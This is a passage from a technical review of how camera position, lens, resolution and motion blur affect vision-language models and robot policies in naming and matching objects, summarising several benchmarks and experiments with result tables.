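Michalkiewicz and colleagues asked a narrower question, which is how much an encoder's output changes when the camera moves slightly. For a view v with n neighbouring views u, they computed an instability score:

s(v) = (1/n) Σ [1 − cos(f(v), f(u))]

Here f(v) is the encoder's vector for the view and cos is the cosine similarity. They labelled the 3% of views with the highest scores as unstable, separately for each encoder and each set of pictures. They then sorted the unstable views into two groups by an automatic clustering of the vectors:

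- *Accidental* views happen to conceal an object's shape, such as a painting seen exactly edge-on.
- *Out-of-distribution* views show an object from an angle that is rare in the training pictures, such as a cushion from an uncommon side or an object upside down.

Michalkiewicz and colleagues applied this to nine encoders and two sets of pictures. ABO has 8,200 products from an online shop, each rendered from 72 directions, and CO3D has pictures from videos of real objects. The table shows the percentage of pictures that CLIP named correctly. For the rows marked "trained layer", the researchers trained a small classifier on CLIP's vectors instead of comparing them with names.

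| Pictures | Method | Stable | Out-of-distribution | Accidental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABO | Closest name | 40.2 | 22.5 | 0.8 |
| ABO | Right name among closest five | 68.7 | 42.6 | 3.0 |
| ABO | Trained layer | 89.6 | 74.0 | 63.2 |
| CO3D | Closest name | 78.6 | 68.5 | 48.4 |
| CO3D | Trained layer | 98.8 | 95.2 | 77.5 |

Accidental views greatly reduce every encoder's accuracy. Out-of-distribution views of the filmed objects did much less harm, especially to stronger encoders. With a trained layer, for example, SigLIP scored 99.9% on stable views of these objects and 99.1% on out-of-distribution views.

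Some of the gap between the columns arises because the groups contain different mixes of objects. A painting has two accidental views and a side table may have none, so the accidental group contains more flat objects. The trained layer may benefit from this, since a thin vertical line in a furniture catalogue is probably wall art, and a classifier can learn that without recognizing the painting.

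Unstable views are also rare by definition. If 3% of the CO3D pictures were accidental views and CLIP correctly named the object in only 48.4% of them, its average over all pictures would be less than one point below its score on the stable ones. But the researchers chose the 3% cut-off, and a robot does not sample angles at random. If a tray lies edge-on to a robot's stationary head camera, it stays edge-on in every picture until the tray or the camera moves.

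CLIP can still misname an object seen from a stable view, because stability means only that nearby views give similar vectors. CLIP's closest name was wrong for about 60% of the stable views in ABO, partly because ABO's product categories overlap.

Michalkiewicz and colleagues also tested descriptions, which are closer to what a proposer receives. They had LLaVA-1.5 describe each ABO picture and compared the result with a reference caption. The share of captions that matched well was significantly higher for stable views than for accidental ones, and in one accidental view the model described a dresser as a book. But LLaVA-1.5 also wrote the reference captions, after the researchers told it what the main object was. The score therefore measures how much the model's description changes when it is given the main object, and a wrong detail that appears in both captions doesn't lower the score.

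### Camera height and lens in ENACT

*ENACT* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested complete VLMs on pictures from a simulated robot's camera, and retested two of them with other camera heights and lenses. The pictures came from recordings made in BEHAVIOR, a simulator in which a robot carries out household activities. A program picked out moments in 29 of these recordings when something had changed, such as the fridge opening or a gripper picking up a knife. The simulator keeps an exact record of every object's state, so the program could identify what had changed between any two pictures.

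The benchmark turns these moments into sequences of three to ten pictures. In the forward task, the model gets the first picture and an ordered list of the actions between the pictures, and has to put the remaining pictures in order. In the inverse task, it gets the pictures in order and has to order the actions. The benchmark has 8,972 questions. Its main score, pairwise accuracy, is the share of steps in the model's answer that fit the record.

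Wang and colleagues gave the same questions to 30 models and three people. On the forward task, GPT-5 scored 84.6% with three pictures and 46.9% with ten, while people scored 93.6% and 95.1%.

They then tested GPT-5 mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, with different camera settings. The standard camera stood 1.75 metres above the floor and had an aperture of 40. In this simulator, aperture means the width of the virtual image sensor, so a higher number gives a wider view. They asked 150 forward and 150 inverse questions at each camera setting.

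| Change | Forward task | Inverse task |
|---|---|---|
| Aperture 30 (narrower view) | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Aperture 60, aperture 80 or fisheye | Significantly worse | Significantly worse |
| Camera 0.5 m higher | 13 points worse, significant | 6 points worse, not significant |
| Camera 0.25 m lower | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| More or less realistic rendering | No significant difference | No significant difference |

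InternVL3.5-241B, a large open model, also changed by more than five points in the settings that hurt GPT-5 mini, but with weaker statistical support.

Wang and colleagues conclude that VLMs favour views like those of a human eye. The results fit this, but object size could explain part of them. With other settings fixed, an aperture of 80 fits twice the width of scene into the same 512 pixels as an aperture of 40, so an object in the middle appears half as wide. A camera at 2.25 metres looks down on the worktop more steeply, but it is also farther away, which makes objects smaller in the picture. If larger objects always help, size can't be the whole explanation, because an aperture of 30 enlarged everything by a third without a significant gain. However, it also cut off the edges of the scene. The tests of camera settings included only models, so they don't show whether people would also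 find the wide pictures harder.

Wang and colleagues lowered the camera by only 25 centimetres because a lower one consistently lost sight of the relevant objects. A robot with its camera at table height would therefore face a different problem, since many objects would be out of view. Each test also had 150 questions, so a real loss of a few points can easily fail to reach significance, as the six-point drop in the inverse task did.

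To test whether realism mattered, the researchers tried two other rendering methods and had an image generator redraw the simulator's frames as photographs. None of these changes made a significant difference. They also wrote 960 questions about real videos of a kitchen, a dinner table and a workspace. On the forward task, InternVL3.5-241B scored 80.0% with three pictures and 25.7% with ten, compared with 75.8% and 25.2% in the simulator. The simulated pictures therefore probably don't explain the models' errors on this task.

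### Hallucinated state changes and what an ordering task measures

Wang and colleagues also classified GPT-5's errors over the whole benchmark, with the standard camera. In the forward task, 43.9% of the errors were hallucinations and 37.1% were omissions. In another 12.4%, the model had the right object and kind of change but the wrong direction, such as a knife put down instead of picked up. In 6.3%, it mistook one object for another.

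A hallucination here is a change of state that did not happen at that step, unlike an object hallucination, which is a description of an object that isn't there. GPT-5 returned only a list of picture numbers, and the researchers calculated which changes that order implied. For example, if the fridge opens and then the robot picks up a knife, the model might swap the two resulting pictures. The knife would then be in the gripper after the first step, which counts as a hallucinated change. It would go back to the worktop in the second step, which counts as a change in the wrong direction. The model could make both errors even if it recognized the fridge and the knife perfectly.

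In the inverse task, hallucinations and omissions each made up 41.8% of the errors. The two shares have to be equal when a model rearranges a fixed list, because an action missing from its proper place appears as an extra one elsewhere. Wang and colleagues take the many hallucinations as a sign that models rely on patterns learned from text instead of the pictures. The error shares alone don't establish this, because a model that sees well but loses track of the sequence would produce them too.

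ENACT shows that the camera affects what a VLM can extract from pictures, because accuracy dropped when the lens or height changed while the questions and correct answers stayed the same. It does not show how many objects a model would miss or misname. Each question already names the objects, so the model has to match "carving knife" to something in the picture but never has to come up with the name. A 13-point drop in ordering accuracy could accompany a much smaller or a larger drop in recall.

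### Moving the camera for a second look

A robot can move and look again. Fan and colleagues trained a program to choose the camera's next position and to combine what CLIP extracted from all the views, giving more weight to the clearer ones. They did not change CLIP itself. The table gives the percentage of objects named correctly on the rendered 3D models (six views each) and in simulated homes (ten views each).

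| Method | 3D models | Simulated homes |
|---|---|---|
| One view | 29.6 | 24.9 |
| Random moves | 35.4 | 25.1 |
| Largest possible moves | 36.7 | not tested |
| Keeping the object in the centre | not tested | 26.2 |
| Trained moves, last view only | 47.4 | not tested |
| Trained moves, all views combined | 53.3 | 28.0 |

On the 3D models, most of the gain came from choosing good positions. Random moves added about six points, while trained moves added almost 24. How the views were combined mattered less, since simply averaging CLIP's vectors gave 50.6%.

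In the simulated homes, the same approach gained only 3.1 points. Smaller camera moves probably explain much of the difference. The camera could jump up to 60 degrees per step around a 3D model. In a home, each step moved it forward 25 centimetres or turned or tilted it 10 degrees, so nine steps rarely brought it to the other side of an object. Walls and furniture also block many positions. A wrist camera can change its angle on a small object much faster than a robot can drive around a sofa, so the gain may be larger for a robot arm working at a table.

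Both tests gave the program a target object and asked only for its name. A robot describing a whole table would first have to decide which object needs another look. Michalkiewicz and colleagues trained a classifier that could help with this by predicting, from the vector of a single picture, whether the view was unstable. For CLIP, the classifier was right 88.5% of the time on the rendered products and 72.4% on the filmed objects.

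Most of the classifier's warnings would be false. If 3% of views are unstable and the classifier is right 72.4% of the time on both stable and unstable views, it flags about 29% of all views, and only about 7% of those are unstable. A false warning means taking one more picture, which is usually practical for a robot that is choosing its own practice tasks. The classifier cannot catch a view that is stable but wrong.

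An operator could sometimes ask a second VLM about the same picture instead of taking another. For each pair of nine encoders, Michalkiewicz and colleagues divided the number of views that were unstable for both by the number that were unstable for at least one. The average was 0.52 for accidental views and 0.12 for out-of-distribution ones, so an out-of-distribution angle that is unstable for one encoder is often fine for another. But if a tray lies edge-on to the camera, which is an accidental view, every model gets the same thin line and the robot has to move.

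## Wrist cameras and several cameras at once

A robot with a wrist camera can move its arm to photograph an object up close and from many sides. Many robots combine this camera with another on the head or beside the table, so a VLM can receive several pictures of one scene taken at the same moment. The extra pictures can show details and objects that a single picture lacks, but they help only if the model can work out how the pictures fit together.

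### What a wrist camera captures

A wrist camera's main advantage is that it gets close to objects. With the same lens, an object looks five times as wide from 20 centimetres as from a metre. A mug that covers two patches by two in a head camera's picture would then cover about ten by ten in the wrist camera's, so the language model would get about 100 image vectors for it instead of four. This should help most with small objects, such as a battery or a glue stick.

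A close view also causes problems. A pan whose handle falls outside the frame may look like a plate, and the gripper's fingers can hide part of the object they are about to grasp. With little of the surroundings in view, the model can't use a nearby sink to recognize a bottle as dish soap. When the hand rolls, the horizon tilts and an upright bottle appears to be lying down. Hand movement can also blur the picture.

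*Eye, Robot* (2025) describes both sides of this trade-off for an arm that had to grasp an eraser.

The researchers trained one policy on wrist pictures and another on pictures from a fixed outside camera, using the same recordings and network design. The wrist policy succeeded very often when its camera could see the eraser, but did much worse when the researchers disturbed the set-up and the wrist could not search for the target. The outside-camera policy often touched the eraser but never grasped it, which the researchers attribute to low resolution.

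A wide-angle lens lets a wrist camera see more of its surroundings. *Assessing the Marginal Utility of Exocentric Head Views* (2026) tested a two-armed set-up whose wide-angle wrist cameras could already see the object, the grippers and the goal. Adding a head camera did not consistently improve the policy's success. However, each object covers fewer pixels in a wide-angle image, and in ENACT wider lenses made GPT-5 mini worse at ordering events.

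Wrist cameras can also show what the hands hide from a head camera. *TouchAnything* (2026) measured how well a model estimates where hands touch an object. The score was the overlap between the estimated and true contact areas, divided by the total area the two cover. Adding two wrist views to a head view raised the score slightly, from 0.479 to 0.503 on objects from the training data and from 0.440 to 0.450 on new ones. This score does not measure how well a model names objects.

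### Naming objects from the wrist and from the head

A limited search found no study that compares how well a VLM names objects in wrist and head pictures of the same scene. Tavella and colleagues used a camera on the gripper but had no head camera for comparison. It is therefore unclear whether a wrist camera's extra pixels outweigh the lost context.

Anyone who runs this comparison has to decide whether to count every object on the table or only those in the picture. Suppose the head picture shows all eight objects on a table and the VLM names six, for a recall of 75%. The wrist picture shows three of the eight and the VLM names all three, so its recall is 100% of the objects in view but only 37.5% of those on the table. A proposer that received only the wrist picture would suggest tasks for just those three objects.

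A robot could avoid this by sweeping its hand over the table and combining the pictures. The model would then have to recognize when two pictures show the same pepper. If it can't, it may list one pepper twice or list two peppers as one.

### Matching objects between robot cameras

Feng, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Across Views*, tested this skill with MV-RoboBench, a set of 1,708 multiple-choice questions with five options each, written by trained annotators. The images come from 980 recordings in two public robot datasets, AgiWorld and BridgeV2. The two-armed AgiWorld robot has a camera on its head and one on each gripper, while the BridgeV2 questions use four views of each scene.

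Four of the eight kinds of question concern the layout of the scene:

- *Object matching*: one picture has a red box around an object, and the other pictures have coloured boxes around candidates. The model picks the box that contains the same object. Wrong candidates are often of the same kind or close to the right one, and in about a quarter of the questions the right answer is that no box matches.
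- *Viewpoint*: the model gets a head picture and picks the gripper picture taken at the same moment.
- *Distance*: the model picks the object that is nearest to a gripper, or farthest from it.
- *3D position*: the model picks the set of grid coordinates that fits the marked objects.

The other four kinds cover action: planning a task, choosing the next movement, choosing a path and choosing a grasp. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

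| | Object matching | Viewpoint | Distance | 3D position | All eight kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 17.8 | 20.0 | 19.4 | 19.1 | 19.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 20.5 | 27.3 | 34.8 | 4.9 | 24.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 26.0 | 32.0 | 43.3 | 6.4 | 30.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.5 | 38.3 | 56.2 | 49.0 | 49.5 |
| GPT-5 | 29.0 | 44.1 | 55.2 | 82.4 | 56.4 |
| People | 95.0 | 92.2 | 94.0 | 93.7 | 91.0 |

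The human scores are averages for five people with a computer science background, who had no time limit. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model at object matching but still got three in five questions wrong. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

A model can recognize an object correctly and still match it to the wrong object in another camera's image. Feng and colleagues read samples of wrong answers, with the models' explanations, from GPT-5 and two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. In scenes with several yellow peppers, the smaller Qwen model recognized the peppers but lost track of which one had the red box. It also tended to match objects by position, pairing those at the bottom right of each image. GPT-5 sometimes assumed that every camera must show the same objects, and took a missing object as a sign that the images came from different moments. That assumption is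 often wrong for a wrist camera, because most of the table is outside its view.

Extra views helped the stronger models judge distance. Feng and colleagues repeated four kinds of question with only the picture from the head camera, or from one outside camera for BridgeV2. GPT-5 answered 36.3% of the distance questions correctly from one picture and 55.2% from all of them, and GPT-4.1 improved from 32.8% to 43.3%. The smallest Qwen model stayed at 20.4%. On planning questions, extra views changed no model's score by more than 2.5 points. The researchers did not test gripper pictures alone, so the results don't show which camera is more useful.

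Feng and colleagues also tried adding a scene description, similar to AutoRT's. GPT-4.1 wrote a paragraph describing the scene from all the views, and the tested model received it along with the images. The average score rose by 1.8 points for GPT-4.1, stayed level for the smallest Qwen model and fell by 2.1 points for Gemma 3 12B. The description seems to have done little to help the models combine the views.

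The models also did poorly when no option was right. For seven kinds of question, the researchers replaced the correct option with "None of the above". GPT-5 answered 13.4% of these correctly, Qwen2.5-VL-72B 3.4% and GPT-4.1 0.6%. The instructions told the models to select the single best option, which may have pushed them towards picking an object. Still, if a robot used one of these models to find an object from its wrist picture in its head picture, the model would often give a location even when the object wasn't there.

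Turning the head and outside pictures upside down, while leaving the gripper pictures alone, lowered GPT-5's overall score from 56.4% to 37.7% and its score on 3D positions from 82.4% to 26.5%. Its object-matching score rose from 29.0% to 33.5%, but with about 200 questions that difference could easily be chance. GPT-5 was already so close to guessing on matching that a real loss would have been hard to detect. The test shows that turning a picture disrupts a model's ability to judge direction, but it doesn't show how a tilted wrist picture affects object naming.

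### Matching first-person and third-person video

Video from a head-worn camera resembles a robot's head view, and another camera can film the wearer at the same time. *EgoExoBench* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains 7,330 four-choice questions about such pairs of videos from six public collections. The questions cover eleven skills, such as recognizing the same person or action in both views, finding the camera's wearer in the other video, and predicting what the wearer will do next.

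Each object question shows a clip of someone handling an object, without naming it, and the model must choose which of four clips from the other viewpoint shows the same object in use. GPT-4o answered 57.4% correctly, o4-mini 56.8% and Qwen2.5-VL-72B 56.6%, where guessing would give 25%. Across all eleven skills, o4-mini scored highest, at 48.0%.

He and colleagues tested people on a sample of 30 questions per skill. With three minutes per question, people got 92.2% of the object questions right and 90.1% overall. With one minute, they got 62.2% of the object questions right and 64.6% overall. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 66.7% on the same object questions, about as well as people given one minute. Part of the large gap to the three-minute scores comes from the time needed to watch and compare five clips.

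These scores measure object naming no better than those of MV-RoboBench. The correct clip shows the same moment as the original, so a model could sometimes find it from the person's movements without recognizing the object. A model could also recognize a kettle in every clip that contains one and still fail to compare five clips correctly.

Asking the models to reason step by step lowered their accuracy on most of the skills. Qwen2.5-VL-72B lost about 20 points on matching people and 19 on matching actions. In one example, GPT-4o correctly worked out that the camera's wearer was standing next to someone in a blue jacket, then picked the person in the blue jacket as the wearer.

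### Robot policies and moved cameras

VLA policies work from the same kinds of picture, and researchers have tested them much more thoroughly with moved cameras. *VLATest* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) ran seven policies from 2022 to 2024 in a simulator, on tasks such as picking up a can or putting one object on another. The policies succeeded in 1,434 of the generated scenes. The researchers then repeated those scenes three times with the camera slightly moved and rotated, always keeping the whole scene in view. On average, the policies still succeeded in only 34.0% of them. OpenVLA-7b kept 31.3% of its successes, and the smaller of two Octo policies kept 9.1%. Some of the original successes may have been lucky, which would make the drop look larger than it was.

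In *WARP-VLA*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) instead moved the wrist camera, in simulation. They shifted its mounting by 2, 4 or 6 centimetres, sometimes also tilting it by up to 9 degrees, and changed nothing else. They tested two recent policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, with and without an adapter. The adapter is an extra network that converts the image encoder's output for a moved camera into approximately what the encoder would have produced with the camera in its original position. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts.

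| Shift of the wrist camera | π0.5 | π0.5 with adapter | GR00T N1.7 | GR00T N1.7 with adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2 | 98.2 | 92.1 | 94.1 |
| 2 cm | 90.5 | 95.5 | 86.1 | 88.6 |
| 4 cm | 20.9 | 80.5 | 26.1 | 60.5 |
| 6 cm | 6.1 | 58.8 | 11.8 | 50.4 |

On a real arm with 3D-printed camera mounts, π0.5 succeeded in 78% of attempts with the original mount and in an average of 36.7% with nine altered mounts. The adapter raised that average to 48.7%.

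The policies may have read the scene correctly despite these drops. A policy learns from its training recordings which movement goes with which picture, and that link depends on the camera's position. Suppose a gripper opens to 8 centimetres, and the policy moves the hand until the object appears where objects between the fingers appeared in training. If the camera has shifted 2 centimetres sideways, the hand ends up 2 centimetres off, and an object 3 centimetres wide still fits between the fingers. After a shift of 4 centimetres, a finger comes down on the middle of the object. This may explain why success collapsed between 2 and 4 centimetres.

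Lee and colleagues' results on the real arm fit this explanation. When the camera was moved, π0.5 approached the right object but failed to centre it between the fingers. The adapter worked only on the encoder's output for the moved camera's pictures, so its success suggests that those pictures still contained most of the information the policy needed. Even with the adapter, the policy sometimes located an object accurately and then opened the gripper too early.

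A VLM that names objects doesn't need to know how positions in the image relate to the robot's hand. The correct name for a mug doesn't change when it appears 4 centimetres to the left, so a shift that ruins a policy may not affect how well a VLM reads the scene. Even when a policy goes for the wrong object, the cause can be unclear. One policy that Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested picked up a 7 Up can when told to pick up a Pepsi can. It may have confused the two cans, or it may have recognized both and failed to connect the instruction to the right one.

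Removing the wrist camera leads to the same difficulty. In *FoveaVLA*, Chen, Zha and colleagues (2026) ran π0.5 on a real arm, and it succeeded in 25 of 48 attempts. When they blacked out the wrist picture, it failed every time, although the outside camera still showed the table. The policy had come to depend on the wrist picture and gave almost no attention to the outside one. A VLM could still have listed the objects from the outside picture.

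Chen and colleagues then built a policy without a wrist camera. At each step, it predicts where the gripper and object will be next, crops that region from the outside camera's full-resolution picture, and receives the enlarged crop along with the whole picture. With one outside camera and a distance map, the policy succeeded in 34 of 48 attempts. It succeeded in 10 without the distance map, and in 3 with the map but no crops. Grasping therefore needed both image detail and distance information, whereas naming an object doesn't require distance information.

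To learn whether a new camera mounting affects how the VLM reads a scene, an operator has to test the VLM itself. The simplest way is to photograph the same table from each mounting, have the model list the objects, and compare the lists with what is on the table.

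## Low resolution, small objects and motion blur

A camera's position also determines how many pixels each object gets. Small and distant objects get few, and the software that prepares images for a VLM often shrinks the images, leaving even fewer. Camera movement during the exposure blurs the remaining detail. An operator can estimate these effects from the camera's specifications before running any model.

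### How many pixels an object covers

The focal length in pixels links sizes in the room to sizes in the picture. For a picture W pixels wide with a horizontal field of view θ, it is

f = W / (2 tan(θ/2))

An object of width w at distance Z, near the middle of the picture, covers about f × w / Z pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels. For a 640-pixel-wide picture with a 60-degree field of view, f is about 554. The table shows the results for a 4 cm ping-pong ball. The calculation is for software that shrinks the picture to 224 pixels wide, the input width of several common image encoders, and an encoder that uses 14-pixel patches.

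| Distance | Width in the 640-pixel picture | Width after shrinking | Patches across |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 11 pixels | 3.9 pixels | 0.28 |
| 1 m | 22 pixels | 7.8 pixels | 0.55 |
| 0.5 m | 44 pixels | 15.5 pixels | 1.1 |
| 0.2 m | 111 pixels | 39 pixels | 2.8 |

At 2 metres the ball fills less than a tenth of a patch's area, so that patch's vector mostly describes the table around it. A higher-resolution camera doesn't fix this by itself, because the picture is still shrunk to 224 pixels wide. The ball is 33 pixels wide in a 1,920-pixel-wide picture, but only 3.9 pixels wide after shrinking.

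### Two reasons for missing small objects

Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, trace missed objects to two causes. Either the model receives too few image vectors for the object, or one request contains too much to search and report. They measure the first cause as

S = m × s / t

Here m is the object's width in the original picture, s is the factor by which software resizes the picture, and t is the width of the square of pixels that the language model receives as one vector. In current models this square is often wider than 14 pixels, measuring 32 pixels in the GPT and Qwen models that Shi and colleagues tested and 28 in the Claude models. If a user sends a GPT model the 640-pixel picture unchanged, the ball at 2 metres has an S of 11/32, or about 0.35.

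The researchers sent about 187,000 requests to 12 models. Each request contained a picture and an example of the target, and the model had to give the centre of every copy. A point counted as correct if it fell within half a target's width of a copy that no other point had matched. Most of the pictures were architectural drawings, floor plans and artificial test images. Another 150 were ordinary photographs, and none came from robots.

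One experiment isolates the first cause by varying only the number of vectors that represent a picture, which Gemini 3.8 lets the user choose. The model found 44% of targets 8 pixels wide at the lowest setting, 54% at the middle one and 71% at the highest. The pixels therefore contained enough information to find more targets than the model found at the lower two settings.

Across the models tested, the S needed to find half the targets ranged from below 0.3 to 1.28, and newer models need less. To reach 90% recall and precision, Gemini 3.8 needed an S of 0.76, while Gemini 4 needed 0.29 with the same number of vectors. Both divide any picture into a grid of about 33 by 33 squares, so the ball at 2 metres would have an S of about 0.57. On clean test images, that is enough for Gemini 4 but not for Gemini 3.8. Images of a real table would probably require a larger S.

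The second cause appeared when the researchers kept S fixed and added targets. Qwen3-VL found both targets in a picture with two, but only 22% of the targets in a picture with 96. Other content also matters. When the researchers put eight sections of a drawing into one request, GPT-5.6's recall fell from 77% to 47%, although half of these requests contained no more than four targets. A crowded table may have the same effect. The newest models do better here too, and GPT-6.1 showed no drop with 324 targets in an artificial picture.

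### What splitting and zooming gain and cost

A user can raise S by enlarging the picture before sending it. Covering a picture of W by H pixels at a given S takes at least

(W × H / m²) × S²

vectors, so doubling S quadruples the cost. Shi and colleagues recommend an S of at least 1.5. For the ball in a 640 by 480 picture, that means about 5,600 vectors instead of the 300 that a GPT or Qwen model would use for the unenlarged picture. GPT-6.1 accepts up to 8,192 per picture, so one request is enough. Qwen3-VL accepts about 2,500, so the user has to split the enlarged picture into at least three parts.

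Shi and colleagues argue that splitting a picture into parts does not lower expected recall if no part shows objects smaller than they appeared when the user sent the whole picture, and if neighbouring parts overlap by one object's width. Every object that was fully visible in the whole picture then also appears complete in some part, at least as large and with less around it. They assume that neither giving the model more vectors per object nor removing other content from the picture lowers recall on average.

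Models lose accuracy when a picture is cut into tiles that don't overlap or when rescaling shrinks small objects. Cutting a picture into quarters without overlap sliced through 9% to 19% of the targets. The common practice of first rescaling every picture to a standard object size shrank the symbols in one small drawing, and GPT-5.4's recall on it fell from 100% to 75%.

The theory's assumptions held up well in most tests. In 40 comparisons on artificial images, the theory predicted which of two requests would find more targets. The results matched the prediction with statistical significance in 24 and significantly contradicted it in none. In other tests, the prediction failed in 4 of 89 comparisons, each time with an OpenAI model that received larger pictures than the researchers' standard input. For example, GPT-5.6's F1 score fell from 89% to 33% when it received large drawings in a high-resolution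 mode. Sending more pixels therefore doesn't guarantee a better reading, and an operator should test any new image setting on a few pictures first.

The table shows the percent recall for the whole picture and for the split version, and the number of input tokens, which providers bill by, that splitting uses.

| Model | Drawings, whole | Drawings, split | Cost | Floor plans, whole | Floor plans, split | Cost |
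|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 97 | 100 | 8.6× | 63 | 61 | 4.4× |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83 | 92 | 5.2× | 51 | 56 | 3.1× |
| Gemini 4 | 85 | 98 | 7.5× | 50 | 57 | 6.7× |
| Gemini 3.8 | 62 | 90 | 7.6× | 25 | 43 | 6.8× |
| Qwen3-VL | 37 | 56 | 6.1× | 5 | 12 | 3.5× |

The gains from splitting were statistically significant for Gemini 3.8 and Qwen3-VL on both drawings and floor plans, and for Gemini 4 on drawings. GPT-6.1 gained almost nothing, because it already found nearly every symbol on the drawings and most of the floor plans it was given fitted into a single part. Cutting photographs into quarters without enlarging them also raised the F1 score for small objects, by 14 points for GPT-5.6 and 20 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

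Some models can choose their own close-ups with a zoom tool. On large drawings, GPT-5.6 reached an F1 score of 97% with this tool, compared with 91% when the researchers cut the drawings into parts for it. It zoomed about 11 times per drawing, and on several it started with a regular grid of crops. With the tool, Gemini 3.8 and Qwen3-VL counted targets about as well as before, but only 64% and 21% of their points, respectively, landed close enough to a target, because they failed to convert positions in a crop into positions in the full picture. A describer that only lists objects wouldn't need this conversion, although it would still have to avoid counting an object twice.

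The gain for a robot is uncertain for two reasons. The models in these tests searched for known targets, whereas a robot's describer must name the objects itself. A symbol on a drawing also looks the same in any surroundings, but a tight crop of a robot's picture can remove context that helps to identify an object, as a wrist camera's close view does.

Enlarging an image cannot add detail that the camera didn't record, so the ball at 2 metres still covers only 11 of the camera's pixels. Cropping recovers detail only when the original picture has more pixels than the model would otherwise receive. A robot with a 640-pixel camera would do better to move closer. At about 46 centimetres, the ball covers 48 pixels and reaches an S of 1.5 in a GPT or Qwen model without enlargement.

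### Names lost after the image encoder

Even when an object is large and sharp, a VLM can misname it. In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested where in a model this happens. They trained a simple classifier on the vectors at each of three stages: after the image encoder, after the network that connects it to the language model, and after the language model. They compared the classifiers' accuracy with that of the VLM's written answers when it had to choose the central object from a list. The table gives the percentage correct for LLaVA-1.5.

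| Stage | Everyday objects and animals | Dog breeds | Bird species |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the image encoder | 96.8 | 91.9 | 92.2 |
| After the connecting network | 95.8 | 88.7 | 87.3 |
| After the language model | 91.1 | 25.9 | 34.1 |
| Written answer | 90.2 | 19.9 | 34.6 |

For dogs and birds, the encoder's vectors contained the information, but the model failed to turn it into the right name. Chandhok and colleagues found that only 0.17% of the examples used to tune LLaVA concerned dog breeds, and they suspect the model had too little practice connecting such details to words. A larger language model helped somewhat. LLaVA-NEXT, a successor, named 31.0% of the dogs correctly with 7 billion parameters and 49.4% with 34 billion.

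The comparison favours the classifiers, which had trained on labelled pictures of exactly these breeds and species, but the gap is still too large to ignore. If a robot's VLM calls a torque wrench a spanner, a sharper camera image may not change the answer, since the encoder may already have captured the difference. But when a ball covers a quarter of a patch, much of its detail is lost before the encoder starts. Chandhok and colleagues asked about central objects, so their high encoder scores are weak evidence for how well encoders capture objects that small.

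### How movement smears a picture

A camera collects light for a short time, the exposure, and anything that shifts across the sensor during that time leaves a streak. When the camera pans or tilts, the streak near the middle of the picture has a length of

b = f × ω × T

where ω is the turning rate in radians per second and T is the exposure in seconds. At 1 radian per second (about 57 degrees) and an exposure of 20 milliseconds, the 640-pixel camera produces a streak of 554 × 1 × 0.02, or about 11 pixels. That equals the width of the ball at 2 metres. The ball becomes a smudge 22 pixels long that has full contrast only at its centre. At 0.2 metres the same streak is a tenth of the ball's width and affects mainly the edges.

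Distance does not appear in this formula, so turning the camera blurs near and far objects equally. When the camera moves sideways at speed v, however, an object at distance Z leaves a streak of f × v × T / Z. A hand moving at 25 centimetres per second blurs an object 20 centimetres away by about 14 pixels and one 2 metres away by 1.4. An object in the gripper stays sharp because it moves with the wrist camera. Rolling the hand blurs the edges of the picture but leaves the centre sharp.

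Blur shrinks in proportion to exposure time. At 5 milliseconds, the 11-pixel streak shortens to about 3 pixels, but the sensor collects a quarter of the light, which roughly doubles the grain relative to the image. In a dim room, the operator has to choose between blur and grain. A robot selecting its next practice task can usually avoid the choice by stopping before it takes the picture.

### VLM-RobustBench

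*VLM-RobustBench* (2026), by Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, altered pictures in 49 ways and measured how much worse nine open VLMs then answered multiple-choice questions. It applied 42 of the changes at three strengths and the other seven, such as mirroring, at only one. The models answered 869 questions from MMBench, a general test of perception and reasoning, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which asks expert questions in many subjects. Removing the picture lowered accuracy by 46.7 points on MMBench but by only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, so MMBench is the better test of what models see.

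The table shows how many points of accuracy models lost on MMBench at low, middle and high strength. Each figure is an average over three sizes of the model.

| Change | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarging the picture 1.5, 3 or 6 times | 2.3 / 13.1 / 28.7 | 3.8 / 17.6 / 30.6 |
| Elastic warping, as if on a rubber sheet | 0.8 / 6.0 / 25.3 | 0.8 / 7.9 / 26.3 |
| Zoom blur, as if moving forward | 0.6 / 4.7 / 10.9 | 1.6 / 7.2 / 13.4 |
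| Glass blur, which scrambles nearby pixels | 7.0 / 5.6 / 4.1 | 9.8 / 8.3 / 7.1 |
| Motion blur with a window of 5, 9 or 15 pixels | not listed | 0.7 / 3.1 / 7.3 |
| Shot noise, the grain of dim light | 0.6 / 2.2 / 5.1 | 3.3 / 6.0 / 12.4 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.6 |

The 11-pixel streak from the turning camera falls between the middle and high levels of motion blur, where InternVL3.5 lost between 3 and 7 points. Strong grain lowered its score more than strong motion blur did. An operator who shortens the exposure to reduce blur could therefore lose accuracy to grain instead, depending on the model.

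The image damage that looks worst to a person isn't always the most harmful to a model. Glass blur did the most harm at its lowest strength, which barely changes how the picture looks. This may be because stronger versions smooth over the jagged edges that glass blur creates when it scrambles pixels. Turning a picture upside down lowered scores by an average of 10.3 points and mirroring it lowered them by 6.9, although some of that loss comes from questions about left and right whose answers change with the flip. Tilting a picture by up to 30 degrees was not among the five most harmful changes for any model on MMBench, which is reassuring for cameras mounted slightly crooked.

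### Why resampling can hurt more than blur

Enlarging, shrinking or warping a picture involves resampling, which means computing a new grid of pixels from the old one. Enlarging was the most harmful change in VLM-RobustBench, lowering individual models' MMBench scores by 26 to 34 points at the highest strength. Enlarging keeps all the original information, so lost detail cannot explain the drop. Shrinking pictures to 15% of their size removes most of the detail, yet it lowered the scores of the four model families by only 5 to 10 points.

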